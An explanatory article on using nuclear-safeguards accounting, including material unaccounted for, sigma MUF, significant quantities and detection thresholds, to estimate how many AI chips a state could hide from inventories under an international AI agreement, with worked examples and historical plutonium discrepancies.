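# Accounting uncertainty in national AI chip inventories and the smallest detectable diversion

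## Material unaccounted for and how it applies to AI chips

Accounting uncertainty in an AI chip inventory is the margin of error in a count of the chips held by a country, company or data center. It matters for international agreements on AI because it determines how many chips a state could withhold before its records showed a gap. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem with plutonium and uranium since the 1960s. They compare the amount of material a plant should hold with the amount it does hold, and call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF.

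An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 1.5 of them as one H100e.

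An H100e figure therefore measures computing capacity rather than the number of chips, and it is based on nominal specifications that chips may not reach in practice. Losing 10,000 TPUv7s would mean losing 23,000 H100e, while losing the same number of Trainium2s would mean losing about 6,700. Inspectors need both the chip count, which they can check against serial numbers, and the capacity, which determines what someone could do with the missing chips.

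Agreements on AI would mostly limit computation, which nobody can see from outside the building where it runs. They would count chips instead, because very large computations need thousands of specialized chips, which are physical objects made in a handful of factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limiting or verifying AI development. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include tracking of chip production.

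### The balance equation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, gives the standard formula in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Inspectors apply the formula to one material balance area over one material balance period. The area is a plant or part of a plant where they can determine what enters, what leaves and what is there. The period is the time between two physical inventories. The table defines the terms and applies the formula to two fictitious sites: a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and a data center that opens the year with 10,000 chips.

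| Term | Meaning | Reprocessing plant (kg of plutonium) | Data center (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PB | Physical inventory at the beginning | 50 | 10,000 |
| X | Increases: receipts, imports, production | 800 | 2,000 |
| Y | Decreases: shipments, exports, losses, discards | 790 | 500 |
| PB + X − Y | Book inventory | 60 | 11,500 |
| PE | Physical inventory at the end | 57 | 11,460 |
| MUF | Book inventory minus physical inventory | 3 | 40 |

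The plant could be missing 3 kg of plutonium even if nobody took any. Scales and laboratory analyses have errors, and staff can only estimate the material left in pipes and filters, known as hold-up. Based on operating experience, the IAEA expects a relative uncertainty of 1% when a plant of this type closes its plutonium balance, which is 8 kg on 800 kg of throughput. This is the standard error of the balance (σMUF, or sigma MUF), the typical size of the discrepancy that errors alone would produce without any diversion. A gap of 3 kg is well within it. Inspectors need statistics to decide how far beyond it a gap must be before they should raise an alarm.

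The data center's gap is roughly a third of one percent of the book inventory, much smaller than the plant's 5%. Yet inspectors would be less willing to accept it because of the form of the material.

### Items and bulk

The IAEA sorts nuclear material into item form and bulk form. Material in item form is made up of units that staff can identify individually, such as fuel assemblies. Bulk material is liquid, gas or powder in loose form. Inspectors expect a non-zero MUF in a bulk area, but MUF in an item area should be zero. The IAEA treats any other result there as a sign of a problem to investigate, though perhaps only an accounting mistake.

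Chips count as items. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that inspectors use unique chip identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present and that none is missing. A perfect count of this kind has no measurement error. The 40 missing chips in the example then correspond to 40 serial numbers, and investigators can try to trace each one. They might find that 25 went out in an unrecorded repair shipment and ten are on a shelf of spares, which leaves five unexplained. Investigators can't trace 3 kg of missing plutonium this way because it carries no label.

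Serial numbers also matter because MUF is a net figure. If 40 listed chips are missing and 40 unlisted ones are in their place, MUF is zero, and only a comparison of serial numbers would reveal the swap. At item facilities, the IAEA therefore identifies items and checks that they are intact, as well as counting them.

Uranium fuel pellets are solid, separate objects, but the IAEA classes them as bulk material when the accounts do not identify each pellet. By the same reasoning, chips count as items only for someone who has the list of serial numbers, which outside analysts do not. Companies do not disclose exact sales for most chip types, so You and colleagues estimate them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. In most of the 90% intervals that Epoch AI publishes (ranges that the estimators believe have a 90% chance of containing the true value), the upper bound is about twice the lower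 bound. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, that implies a standard error of 20 to 25%. In the IAEA's table of expected uncertainties, most processing plants are at or below 1%, and the only entry that reaches 25% is separate storage of nuclear waste.

So the uncertainty in a chip balance comes from the records. Some are missing, like the repair shipment above. Others exist but are private, as with sales ledgers. And some may be false. The IAEA lists ways in which an operator might disguise a diversion, and most of them translate to chips without much effort:

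- An operator can understate receipts or overstate discards, for instance by writing off working chips as failed and scrapped.
- It can borrow material from another facility while the inspectors are present. Servers travel more easily than plutonium does.
- It can put dummies in place of the real items, such as dead or obsolete boards in the racks.

At a bulk plant, someone can also divert a small amount of material and let ordinary measurement error cover the loss, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. This does not work against a full serial-number count, which has no measurement error. Someone diverting chips has to falsify a record, deceive the inspectors during their visit, or never declare the chips.

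### Correctness and completeness

Undeclared chips are the harder problem. The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration, meaning that what a state declared is true, and its completeness, meaning that the state declared everything that exists. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to nuclear weapons despite inspections. In response to these failures, the IAEA began a reform in 1993, Programme 93+2, to strengthen its ability to verify completeness as well as correctness. The reform led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, under which states give inspectors more information and access.

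A material balance can test whether a declaration is complete only when the figure for production or deliveries comes from someone other than the party under inspection. Suppose a state starts with no chips, receives 100,000 in a year, declares 92,000 and hides the other 8,000 in an undeclared building. Inspectors visit every declared data center and find 92,000 chips, so the declaration is correct but incomplete. If they use the state's own figures, MUF is (0 + 92,000 − 0) − 92,000, which is zero. It would also be zero if the state had declared 20,000 and hidden 80,000, because the hidden chips are missing from both the book inventory and the physical count. If the inspectors instead take X, the number of chips added during the year, from the manufacturers' delivery records, the book inventory becomes 100,000 and MUF in the first case becomes 8,000.

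Chips that a state hides before accounting begins are missing from the opening inventory (PB) and from every later count. Even perfect records of new production would not reveal them, so inspectors would also need sales records from before the agreement.

An outside source for these figures plausibly exists for most countries. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even classified government programs will probably have bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. That argument is weaker for a state whose own companies make the chips, most obviously China, because the producer and the party under inspection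 may answer to the same government. China's leading designer, Huawei, relied on TSMC for the logic dies in its AI chips until the United States tightened export controls, according to You and colleagues. If more of that work moves to China, outside records will cover less of it.

Manufacturers' records are also limited because they identify the first buyer, who may not be the present holder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of computing capacity into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. A worldwide production total includes those chips, but a national balance for China that used official exports for X would omit them.

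Koopmanschap and Barten use the worldwide total of 20.2 million AI chips to put a rough upper limit on hidden stock. Public evidence connects 15.7 million of these chips to a named owner. The researchers expect further work to trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving something like a million unattributed. Most of those may be in ordinary data centers owned by companies too small to attract attention, but public evidence cannot confirm this. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, an agreement covers only the computing power that its parties choose to show. They also find that existing proposals give more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding unknown ones. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a verification scheme for rival states, calls undeclared data centers a very important problem but leaves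 them out of scope.

When inspectors check declared chips against a declared list, they do item accounting, with an error close to zero. If they replace the declared X with an outside estimate, they add that estimate's error to the balance. With a standard error of 20% on 100,000 deliveries, the uncertainty is 20,000 chips, so the 8,000 in the hidden building can't be distinguished from estimation error. Full access to manufacturers' serial-number records would avoid this problem if the records had not been falsified. Without such access, a test of completeness for chips looks much more like bulk accounting at a reprocessing plant than item accounting at a fuel store.

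### The significant quantity

Whether an error of that size is tolerable depends on how many chips would matter. For nuclear material the IAEA answers with the significant quantity, which it defines as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The main values are:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
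| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

In practice, the IAEA uses significant quantities to set inspection goals, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The values allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they are not, as people often assume, the minimum needed to build a bomb. Moore estimates that if the IAEA halved its plutonium figure to 4 kg, the value the US Department of Energy uses, it would have to inspect about twice as often.

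In the fictitious reprocessing plant, the standard error of the balance was 8 kg, or one significant quantity of plutonium. Routine error is therefore as large as the diversion that inspectors most want to detect, even though a 1% error is good by industry standards. A percentage error means little until it is multiplied by the size of the stock and compared with a threshold.

There is no agreed threshold for how many missing chips are significant. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s, and by that standard the data center's 40 missing chips are a serious loss. Other proposals set limits orders of magnitude higher, which would make 40 chips negligible.

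### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Chip accounting can borrow the core of the nuclear method, which is to balance stock against flows, estimate the error in that balance, and compare the error with a threshold. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 IAEA tools and proposed a "Hardware Inventory Report" for data centers, modeled on the itemized list that nuclear facilities submit. Krawec rated the report's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

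The materials themselves are much less alike. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, whereas *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, puts the typical life of an AI chip at a few years. This mostly helps accountants, because a hidden stock of chips loses its value and errors in the opening inventory matter less over time. Epoch AI notes that with sales growing as they have, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all computing capacity even if chips lasted forever. The accounting therefore depends mostly on the figure for recent production, and an answer that takes inspectors three years to reach may come too late to be useful.

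One significant quantity applies to nearly all plutonium, whatever its isotopic mix, but no single number of chips could apply to every model, because some models are several times faster than others. A chip account therefore has to record the model of every item. Baker observes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. Chips emit no such radiation, so they are harder to find once they are missing from the account. Private companies also own most AI chips and treat their purchase records as commercial secrets, so inspectors would have to get access from firms as well as from governments.

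The last difference is that computing does not use up chips. A reactor consumes part of its fuel, and its operators have to estimate the loss and enter it under Y. A training run leaves a chip largely unchanged, which makes the chip balance simpler. But the balance would not reveal a forbidden training job run on declared chips in a declared building, because inspectors would still find every serial number in its rack at the next count. By contrast, a state that wants to turn declared plutonium into a weapon has to remove it from the declared stock, which opens a gap in the balance.

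## How errors in the count set the smallest detectable diversion

Inspectors have to decide in advance how large a gap in the balance will trigger an alarm. That threshold and the standard error of the balance (sigma MUF) determine the smallest diversion they can expect to catch. With the tolerances that nuclear inspectors normally use, that diversion is about 3.29 times sigma MUF.

### From alarm threshold to smallest detectable diversion

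Suppose first that nobody has diverted anything, so the whole gap comes from errors. If the total error is the sum of many small ones, it roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered at zero, with a standard deviation of sigma MUF. In the fictitious reprocessing plant described earlier, sigma MUF was 8 kg of plutonium. Without diversion, the gap would be less than 8 kg in either direction in about two years out of three, and in half of all years the counted amount would be higher than the recorded amount.

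Inspectors then choose an alarm threshold. If they set it at 1.645 standard deviations, they will suspect an honest operator in one balance out of 20, because a normally distributed quantity lands at least that far above its center 5% of the time. At the plant the threshold is 13 kg, so the 3 kg gap in the earlier example raises no alarm.

Now suppose that someone removes an amount D and leaves the books alone. The count falls by D, so every gap that the errors could have produced is larger by D. The bell curve keeps its width and moves to the right, and the chance of an alarm is the share of the curve that now lies above the threshold:

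chance of an alarm = Φ(D/σ − 1.645)

Here σ is sigma MUF, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If D is exactly as large as the threshold, the center of the curve sits on the threshold and half of the curve lies below it. Inspectors would miss a diversion of that size half the time. To catch a diversion 95% of the time, they need the center to lie a further 1.645 sigma above the threshold, which gives the smallest detectable diversion:

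D = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

The table applies the formula to the plant and to a stock of 1 million chips with a standard error of 2%, or 20,000 chips.

| Amount diverted | Plant (kg of plutonium) | Chip stock (chips) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 sigma | 8 | 20,000 | 26% |
| 1.645 sigma (the threshold) | 13 | 33,000 | 50% |
| 2 sigma | 16 | 40,000 | 64% |
| 3.29 sigma | 26 | 66,000 | 95% |
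| 4 sigma | 32 | 80,000 | 99% |

With an error of 2%, a state could hold back 33,000 of the million chips and have an even chance of escaping notice. The 8,000 chips in the undeclared building of the earlier example, where sigma was also 20,000, would raise an alarm only 11% of the time, compared with 5% if the building did not exist.

The 5% and the 95% are policy choices. An advisory group to the IAEA recommended in the 1970s that inspectors aim for a detection probability of 90 to 95% with a false-alarm rate below 5%. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, explain that raising the detection probability alone produces more false alarms, which interrupt a plant's work, and that operators who get too many have ignored the alarms or switched the detection systems off. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded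 Against Diversion?*, argued that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as travelers have done at airports since 2001.

The benefit would be modest, however. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would only lower the smallest detectable diversion from 3.29 to 2.49 sigma. Halving sigma would lower it further without adding false alarms. If every party were honest, an agreement with 40 national balances a year would produce an average of two false alarms a year at the 5% rate and eight at the 20% rate.

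The smallest detectable diversion, 3.29 sigma, can also be read from a published estimate's 90% interval. If the error is normal, the interval runs from 1.645 sigma below the estimate to 1.645 sigma above it, so its full width equals the smallest detectable diversion and half the width equals the alarm threshold. For example, suppose analysts put a country's stock at 1 million chips, with a 90% interval from 967,000 to 1,033,000, and inspectors compare that estimate with an exact count of the declared chips. The smallest detectable diversion is then 66,000 chips. This shortcut works only if the estimate is the sole uncertain figure in the balance. If the count also has errors, sigma must include them.

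### Independent and shared errors

How large sigma becomes depends on whether the individual errors are independent of each other. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for a nuclear accounting program from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives the error model that the IAEA commonly uses:

measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

The random error r takes a new value at every measurement. The systematic error s, for example from a badly calibrated scale, stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument.

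Random errors partly cancel, because some are too high and others too low. Their squares add, so the standard error of a sum is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). Errors that all the measurements share can't cancel in a sum, so they add in full: σ₁ + σ₂ + …

Suppose 1 million chips are delivered in 100 batches of 10,000, and the count of each batch has a standard error of 5%, or 500 chips. If the errors are independent, the total error is 500 × √100 = 5,000 chips. If all the batches share one error, the total error is 500 × 100 = 50,000 chips. In the middle row of the table, each batch has an independent error of 4% and a shared error of 3%, which also combine to 5%.

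| Error in each batch | Error in the total | Smallest detectable diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% independent | 5,000 chips (0.5%) | 16,000 chips |
| 4% independent, 3% shared | 30,000 chips (3%) | 100,000 chips |
| 5% shared | 50,000 chips (5%) | 164,000 chips |

In the mixed case, nearly all the error in the total comes from the shared part, even though it is the smaller part of the error in each batch. The IAEA (1982) concludes in its statistical manual for inspectors that more measurements can make random errors unimportant but do not reduce systematic errors, which ultimately limit what material accounting can achieve.

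At a reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, for example, the IAEA discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analyzing them, which removed undissolved particles of fuel (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*). Inspectors suspected that the plutonium in those particles explained part of the discrepancy in the accounts. Taking more samples would not have helped, because the operator would have filtered those too. Similarly, if an analyst estimates chip sales by dividing a company's revenue by a price that is 5% too low, the count for every quarter will be about 5% too high.

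Some errors affect only part of the data. If one laboratory analyzes half of the samples, only those samples share its bias, so the error in the total falls between the two extremes. Shared errors can also cancel when inspectors subtract one figure from another. If the plant's scales read 1% too high, they overstate the opening inventory of 50 kg by 0.5 kg and the closing inventory of 57 kg by 0.57 kg, so the balance is off by only 0.07 kg.

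Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest one dominates the error in the balance. An error of 20,000 chips in deliveries and one of 5,000 in the physical count combine to about 20,600, and a perfect count would reduce that only to 20,000. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, found this pattern in a model of plants that make uranium fuel. When they raised the inventory from 34% to 81% of the plant's annual throughput, the standard deviation of material unaccounted for (sigma MUF) rose only from 0.30% to 0.37% of throughput, because most of the error came from material flowing through the plant.

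### Rokkasho, Tokai and the US plutonium stock

Sigma MUF tends to grow with the amount of material a plant handles, while the significant quantity stays the same. For the fuel that Reardon and colleagues modeled, one significant quantity is 2,500 kg of uranium. A plant with a throughput of 200 tonnes a year had a sigma MUF of 596 kg, so by the 3.29 rule the smallest detectable diversion was 1,960 kg. At 400 tonnes a year, sigma MUF was 1,189 kg and the smallest detectable diversion was 3,900 kg, well above the significant quantity, even though the measurements were just as accurate in percentage terms.

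Plutonium plants are much further from the goal. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, but it has been delayed for decades, so calculations have to use design figures. The best-known calculation comes from a 1990 critique of IAEA safeguards by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lyman reports that Miller used the IAEA's own formula, the 3.29 rule with sigma written as a percentage of throughput. With a measurement error of 1% and one balance a year, the smallest detectable diversion was 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities.

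That figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. Japan's electric utilities expect 6.6 tonnes, according to SRS Watch (2023), a group that monitors a US nuclear site, while the anti-nuclear network WISE International estimates around nine. The smallest detectable diversion would be 217 kg (27 significant quantities) at 6.6 tonnes and 296 kg (37 significant quantities) at nine. With Miller's figures, a yearly balance would have about a 6% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, one percentage point above the false-alarm rate.

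A measured gap of 123 kg would be enough to raise the alarm, and a diversion of 246 kg would produce a gap at least that large 19 times out of 20. Lyman treats these two steps of the test as one when writing that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened.

Real plants have also produced large discrepancies. In January 2003 Japan admitted that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the fuel sent there was estimated to contain. The gap was about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. If the plant's measurements shared an error of 1%, sigma would have been about 70 kg, and the gap would have been about three times sigma, well above the alarm threshold.

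A few months later Japan reduced the figure to 59 kg. It said that 106 kg of the rest had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg was stuck in pieces of fuel cladding, and 29 kg had decayed into americium. The remaining 59 kg is less than one sigma but still more than seven significant quantities. Lyman doubted that Japan could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and cladding is among the hardest to measure. The revision mostly moved plutonium from the unexplained gap to other entries in the account, so the balance became only as reliable as the estimates for those entries.

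At a fuel factory on the same site, the gap had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator believed that the missing plutonium was dust inside the sealed boxes where staff handled it, but its instrument for measuring the dust had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. To settle the question, the operator eventually spent $100 million replacing the old equipment and recovering the plutonium from it. In November 1996, it announced that the gap was below 10 kg.

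The United States has the largest published gap. In 1996 the US Department of Energy released a balance of all the plutonium the government had produced or acquired over the previous 50 years. Of 111.4 tonnes, 99.5 were still in stock. Nuclear tests, waste, decay and other known removals explained most of the difference, but 2.8 tonnes were unaccounted for, equal to 350 significant quantities. An update covering the years to 2009 lowered this to 2.4 tonnes. The department attributed the gap to imprecise measurements, plutonium stuck in equipment, unmeasured spills, and recording and rounding errors.

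Independent errors alone could hardly have produced the gap. With an independent error of 1% each year on equal amounts of plutonium, sigma for the whole 50 years would be only about 160 kg. If all the years had shared the same 1% error, sigma would be 1.1 tonnes. The official explanation is plausible because spills and plutonium stuck in equipment always push the gap in the same direction, so their effect builds up over the decades. But the effect of a slow theft would build up in the same way, and no one could tell the two apart from the balance alone.

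### The critics and the case for more frequent balances

Miller concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants. Lyman found 15 years later that the expected measurement error at reprocessing plants was still 1%. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, estimated that a state with a large reprocessing plant could take one significant quantity in about a month undetected. On Miller's figures for Rokkasho, a state that did this every month for a year would have roughly a one in three chance of triggering an alarm at the yearly balance.

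Before Miller wrote, the IAEA had acknowledged that it could not meet its detection goals at such plants. According to Kuperman and colleagues, it had adopted a looser goal that existing measurements could meet. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, wrote in Physics and Society (1990) that this goal was 250 kg for a large reprocessing plant. In the mid-1980s the agency decided not to tighten the goal as measurements improved, reasoning that this would penalize operators for measuring well. Lyman notes that the agency dropped the looser goal from its revised 1991 criteria.

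Lovett agreed that safeguards at reprocessing plants were not effective at the time but argued that they could be, and that the remaining obstacles were mostly political. Conventional accounting could already achieve an error of about 0.3%, which would lower the goal to 75 kg. The larger improvement would come from near-real-time accountancy, in which the plant draws up a balance every few days instead of once a year. Staff can do this without emptying the plant because at any moment most of the plutonium is in buffer tanks, where they can measure volume and concentration. They can estimate the rest from the concentration of the solution entering the process.

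Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis (1985), in *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method*, tested the idea in computer simulations at the Karlsruhe nuclear research center. Their reference plant processed 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year and drew up a balance every ten working days, or 20 times a year. Each simulation ran for 20 periods without any diversion, then removed plutonium all at once, in equal portions over 20 periods, or in a pattern between those extremes. The researchers used Page's test, which keeps a running score of how far each new gap departs from the gap expected from earlier balances, and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit.

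At a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection probability, the method could detect the loss of 17 kg of plutonium taken at once or 28 kg taken gradually. A yearly balance at such a plant would detect only diversions above 350 kg. The method was also faster, detecting a sudden loss of 25 kg within three weeks more than 99% of the time. These figures come entirely from simulated data, and the researchers expected somewhat worse performance in a working plant. They also warned that the test might do less well if a diverter took plutonium in one period and returned part of it later.

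But more frequent balances do not necessarily help detect a slow diversion. Shoman summarizes a result by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech, who found that if inspectors do not know how a loss is spread over several periods, their best test is a single balance covering the whole time. Monthly balances are each more precise than a yearly one, but each captures only part of the diversion.

Suppose the chip stock's standard error of 20,000 chips comes from 12 months of deliveries with independent errors, and a state diverts 66,000 chips at a rate of 5,500 a month. A yearly balance would detect the diversion 95% of the time. Monthly tests need a higher threshold, because 12 tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over the year. With the threshold raised to keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 5%, the monthly tests would detect the diversion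 only about 44% of the time. Monthly tests are much better at detecting a sudden loss, because they could detect about 25,000 chips taken in a single month, while the yearly balance would still need a loss of 66,000.

This seems to contradict the Karlsruhe result, in which frequent balances made even gradual diversion far easier to detect. The 20 periods without diversion at the start probably explain the difference. A badly calibrated instrument pushes every balance in the same direction, so inspectors can estimate its bias from a run of balances without diversion and subtract it from later ones. The remaining error is mostly independent from one balance to the next and is much smaller. This advantage disappears if diversion was under way from the first balance, because it then looks like part of the plant's normal pattern. Gupta and colleagues therefore made a period without diversion a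 condition of their method. A chip agreement would have no such period if a state was already hiding chips when accounting began, a possibility that inspectors also had to consider with South Africa's opening declaration of nuclear material.

Diverters can also spread a loss over several years. CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, from a Japanese anti-nuclear group, points out that yearly gaps below one significant quantity can add up to more than one. Inspectors can test the running total to catch this. Over five years of independent errors, sigma for the total grows by a factor of √5, or 2.2, while the total taken by a steady diversion grows fivefold. With a yearly sigma of 20,000 chips, inspectors could then detect a diversion of about 29,000 chips a year instead of 66,000. By then the state would have taken 147,000 chips, many of them already out of date. If the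 five years share the same error, sigma also grows fivefold, and testing the running total does not lower the detectable yearly diversion.

Experience at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, suggests that near-real-time accountancy is harder in practice than in simulations. In 2001 the plant's operator and the European safeguards authority described the method as fully operational there. As Lyman recounts, a pipe later leaked for about eight months before the plant's accountants noticed an anomaly in March 2005, and confirming the leak took another month. By then the pipe had released solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. The accountants noticed the loss before any safety instrument detected it, but far too late to meet the IAEA's goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

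Nuclear safeguards also use seals and cameras, which can show that nobody opened a tank or moved a fuel assembly, however large the error in the material balance. Kuperman and colleagues note that reprocessing plants put seals on plutonium tanks and cameras over spent fuel pools, but that many parts of a plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for inspectors to watch this way. They call such measures a useful complement that can't replace better accounting. Chips in racks should be easier to seal and film than liquid in pipes. But seals and cameras protect only chips that inspectors already know about, and can't correct an estimate of how many chips a country received.

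### Judged and lopsided intervals

The 3.29 rule assumes that inspectors know sigma. At a nuclear plant, they can estimate it by repeatedly measuring reference objects of known value. But according to the IAEA manual, the calculated sigma almost never exactly equals the true one, because people estimate the errors imperfectly or combine them wrongly. Inspectors therefore compare it with figures from similar plants.

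An analyst who estimates chip sales has no such reference objects, so the 90% interval is a judgment about how wrong the estimate might be. Analysts may run thousands of simulations to produce it, but the simulations combine their judgments without testing them. Analysts can test the intervals only by waiting for the true figures and counting how many of the intervals contained them.

Suppose only 60% of an analyst's 90% intervals contain the true value. If the errors are normal and unbiased, their real standard deviation is almost twice what the intervals imply. An inspector who relied on the stated interval of 967,000 to 1,033,000 chips would get false alarms 20% of the time instead of 5%, and would catch a diversion of 66,000 chips 80% of the time instead of 95%. At the intended rates, the smallest diversion the inspector could detect would be about 129,000 chips.

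Published intervals for chips also often extend further above the estimate than below it, with an upper bound about twice the lower one. For example, an estimate of 1 million might have a 90% interval from 707,000 to 1,414,000. This kind of error multiplies the true stock instead of adding to it, so in 90% of cases the estimate is between 0.707 and 1.414 times the true stock.

The smallest detectable diversion is now less than the full width of this interval, 707,000 chips. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors should raise the alarm only when their estimate is more than 1.414 times the declared stock. To catch a diversion 95% of the time, they need even an estimate 29% below the true stock to exceed that threshold, which happens only if the true stock is at least twice the declared one. A state with 1 million chips could therefore declare 500,000 and hide the other 500,000 before inspectors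 had a 95% chance of catching it.

If the upper bound is R times the lower bound, the smallest detectable diversion is 1 − 1/R of the true stock. For narrow intervals, this is almost the same as the interval's full width as a share of its midpoint. For the interval from 967,000 to 1,033,000, the formula gives 6.4% and the full width gives 6.6%.

Analysts also need to be careful when adding lopsided intervals. Suppose ten companies own about 100,000 chips each, and each estimate has an upper bound twice its lower bound. Adding the lower bounds and the upper bounds gives a total between 707,000 and 1,414,000. That range is correct only if all ten estimates share the same error. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the total is roughly 910,000 to 1.14 million, and the smallest detectable diversion falls from 500,000 chips to about 200,000.

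## Estimating how many chips were made

A chip balance depends mostly on recent production. Manufacturers can count their output almost exactly, but outside analysts have to infer it from revenue, prices and supplies of parts. Their estimates for a single company and year can differ by a factor of four.

### From wafer to sale

To make AI chips, a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC or China's SMIC prints circuits on a silicon wafer. A machine then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. A packaging plant mounts one or more good dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on a base that connects them. Most people call the finished package a chip. After a final test, the company that designed the chip sells it to a server maker or a cloud company.

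Every step leaves a record, but outsiders see little before the sale:

| Step | Record | Who holds it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Wafers started and finished for each customer | Foundry | Analysts' estimates of capacity |
| Die test | Good and bad dies on each wafer | Foundry and designer | Rough yields from analysts and the press |
| Memory | Stacks delivered to each customer | Memory makers | Analysts' estimates of customers' shares |
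| Packaging | Packages started, finished and scrapped | Packaging plant | Analysts' estimates of capacity and its allocation |
| Final test | Result for each package | Designer or test contractor | Almost nothing |
| Sale | Model, quantity, price and buyer | Designer | Revenue, and occasionally a unit total |

Analysts need to know the yield to convert a wafer count into a chip count, and yield falls steeply as dies get larger because one defect can ruin a whole die. In a 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI calculates that a process that yields 70% on a 137-square-millimeter phone chip would yield 12% on an 800-square-millimeter die. The same formula gives 18% for the 665-square-millimeter dies in Huawei's main AI chip of 2025. If the phone chip's yield were 75% instead, the formula would give 25% for those dies. A five-point error in the phone chip's yield thus causes a 40% error in the estimated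 number of AI dies, and the error goes in the same direction for every wafer.

Inspectors would also have to account for unfinished chips, much as nuclear inspectors have to estimate the plutonium in a plant's tanks and pipes. According to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, a Huawei chip takes about eight months to go from wafer to finished package, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC. At Huawei's pace, a company making 1.5 million chips a year would have about a million unfinished ones in its factories at any time.

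### Nvidia's revenue divided by price

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, keeps its invoices private but publishes its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate the number of chips. It takes Nvidia's data center "compute" revenue, which excludes networking equipment, and splits it between chip models using the company's remarks to investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

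In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, compute revenue was $102.3 billion, including about $2 billion from software and cloud services. The H100 and H200, which belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, brought in roughly 80% of the rest, or $80 billion. Epoch AI puts their average price in 2024 between $25,000 and $32,000:

- $80 billion ÷ $32,000 = 2.5 million chips
- $80 billion ÷ $25,000 = 3.2 million chips

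The uncertainty in price alone creates a range of 700,000 chips in the estimate. Uncertainty about Hopper's share of revenue adds much less. If the share could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, and that error were independent of the price error, the range would widen by less than 100,000 chips.

Prices are hard to estimate because large customers negotiate discounts and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. In March 2024, analysts quoted $25,000 to $40,000 for an H100. By September, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported $20,000 to $23,000. In one breakdown, an eight-chip server cost 38% more than the chips alone, but most buyers got their servers from other companies, such as Dell. The resulting error is largely shared across quarters, so it does not average out.

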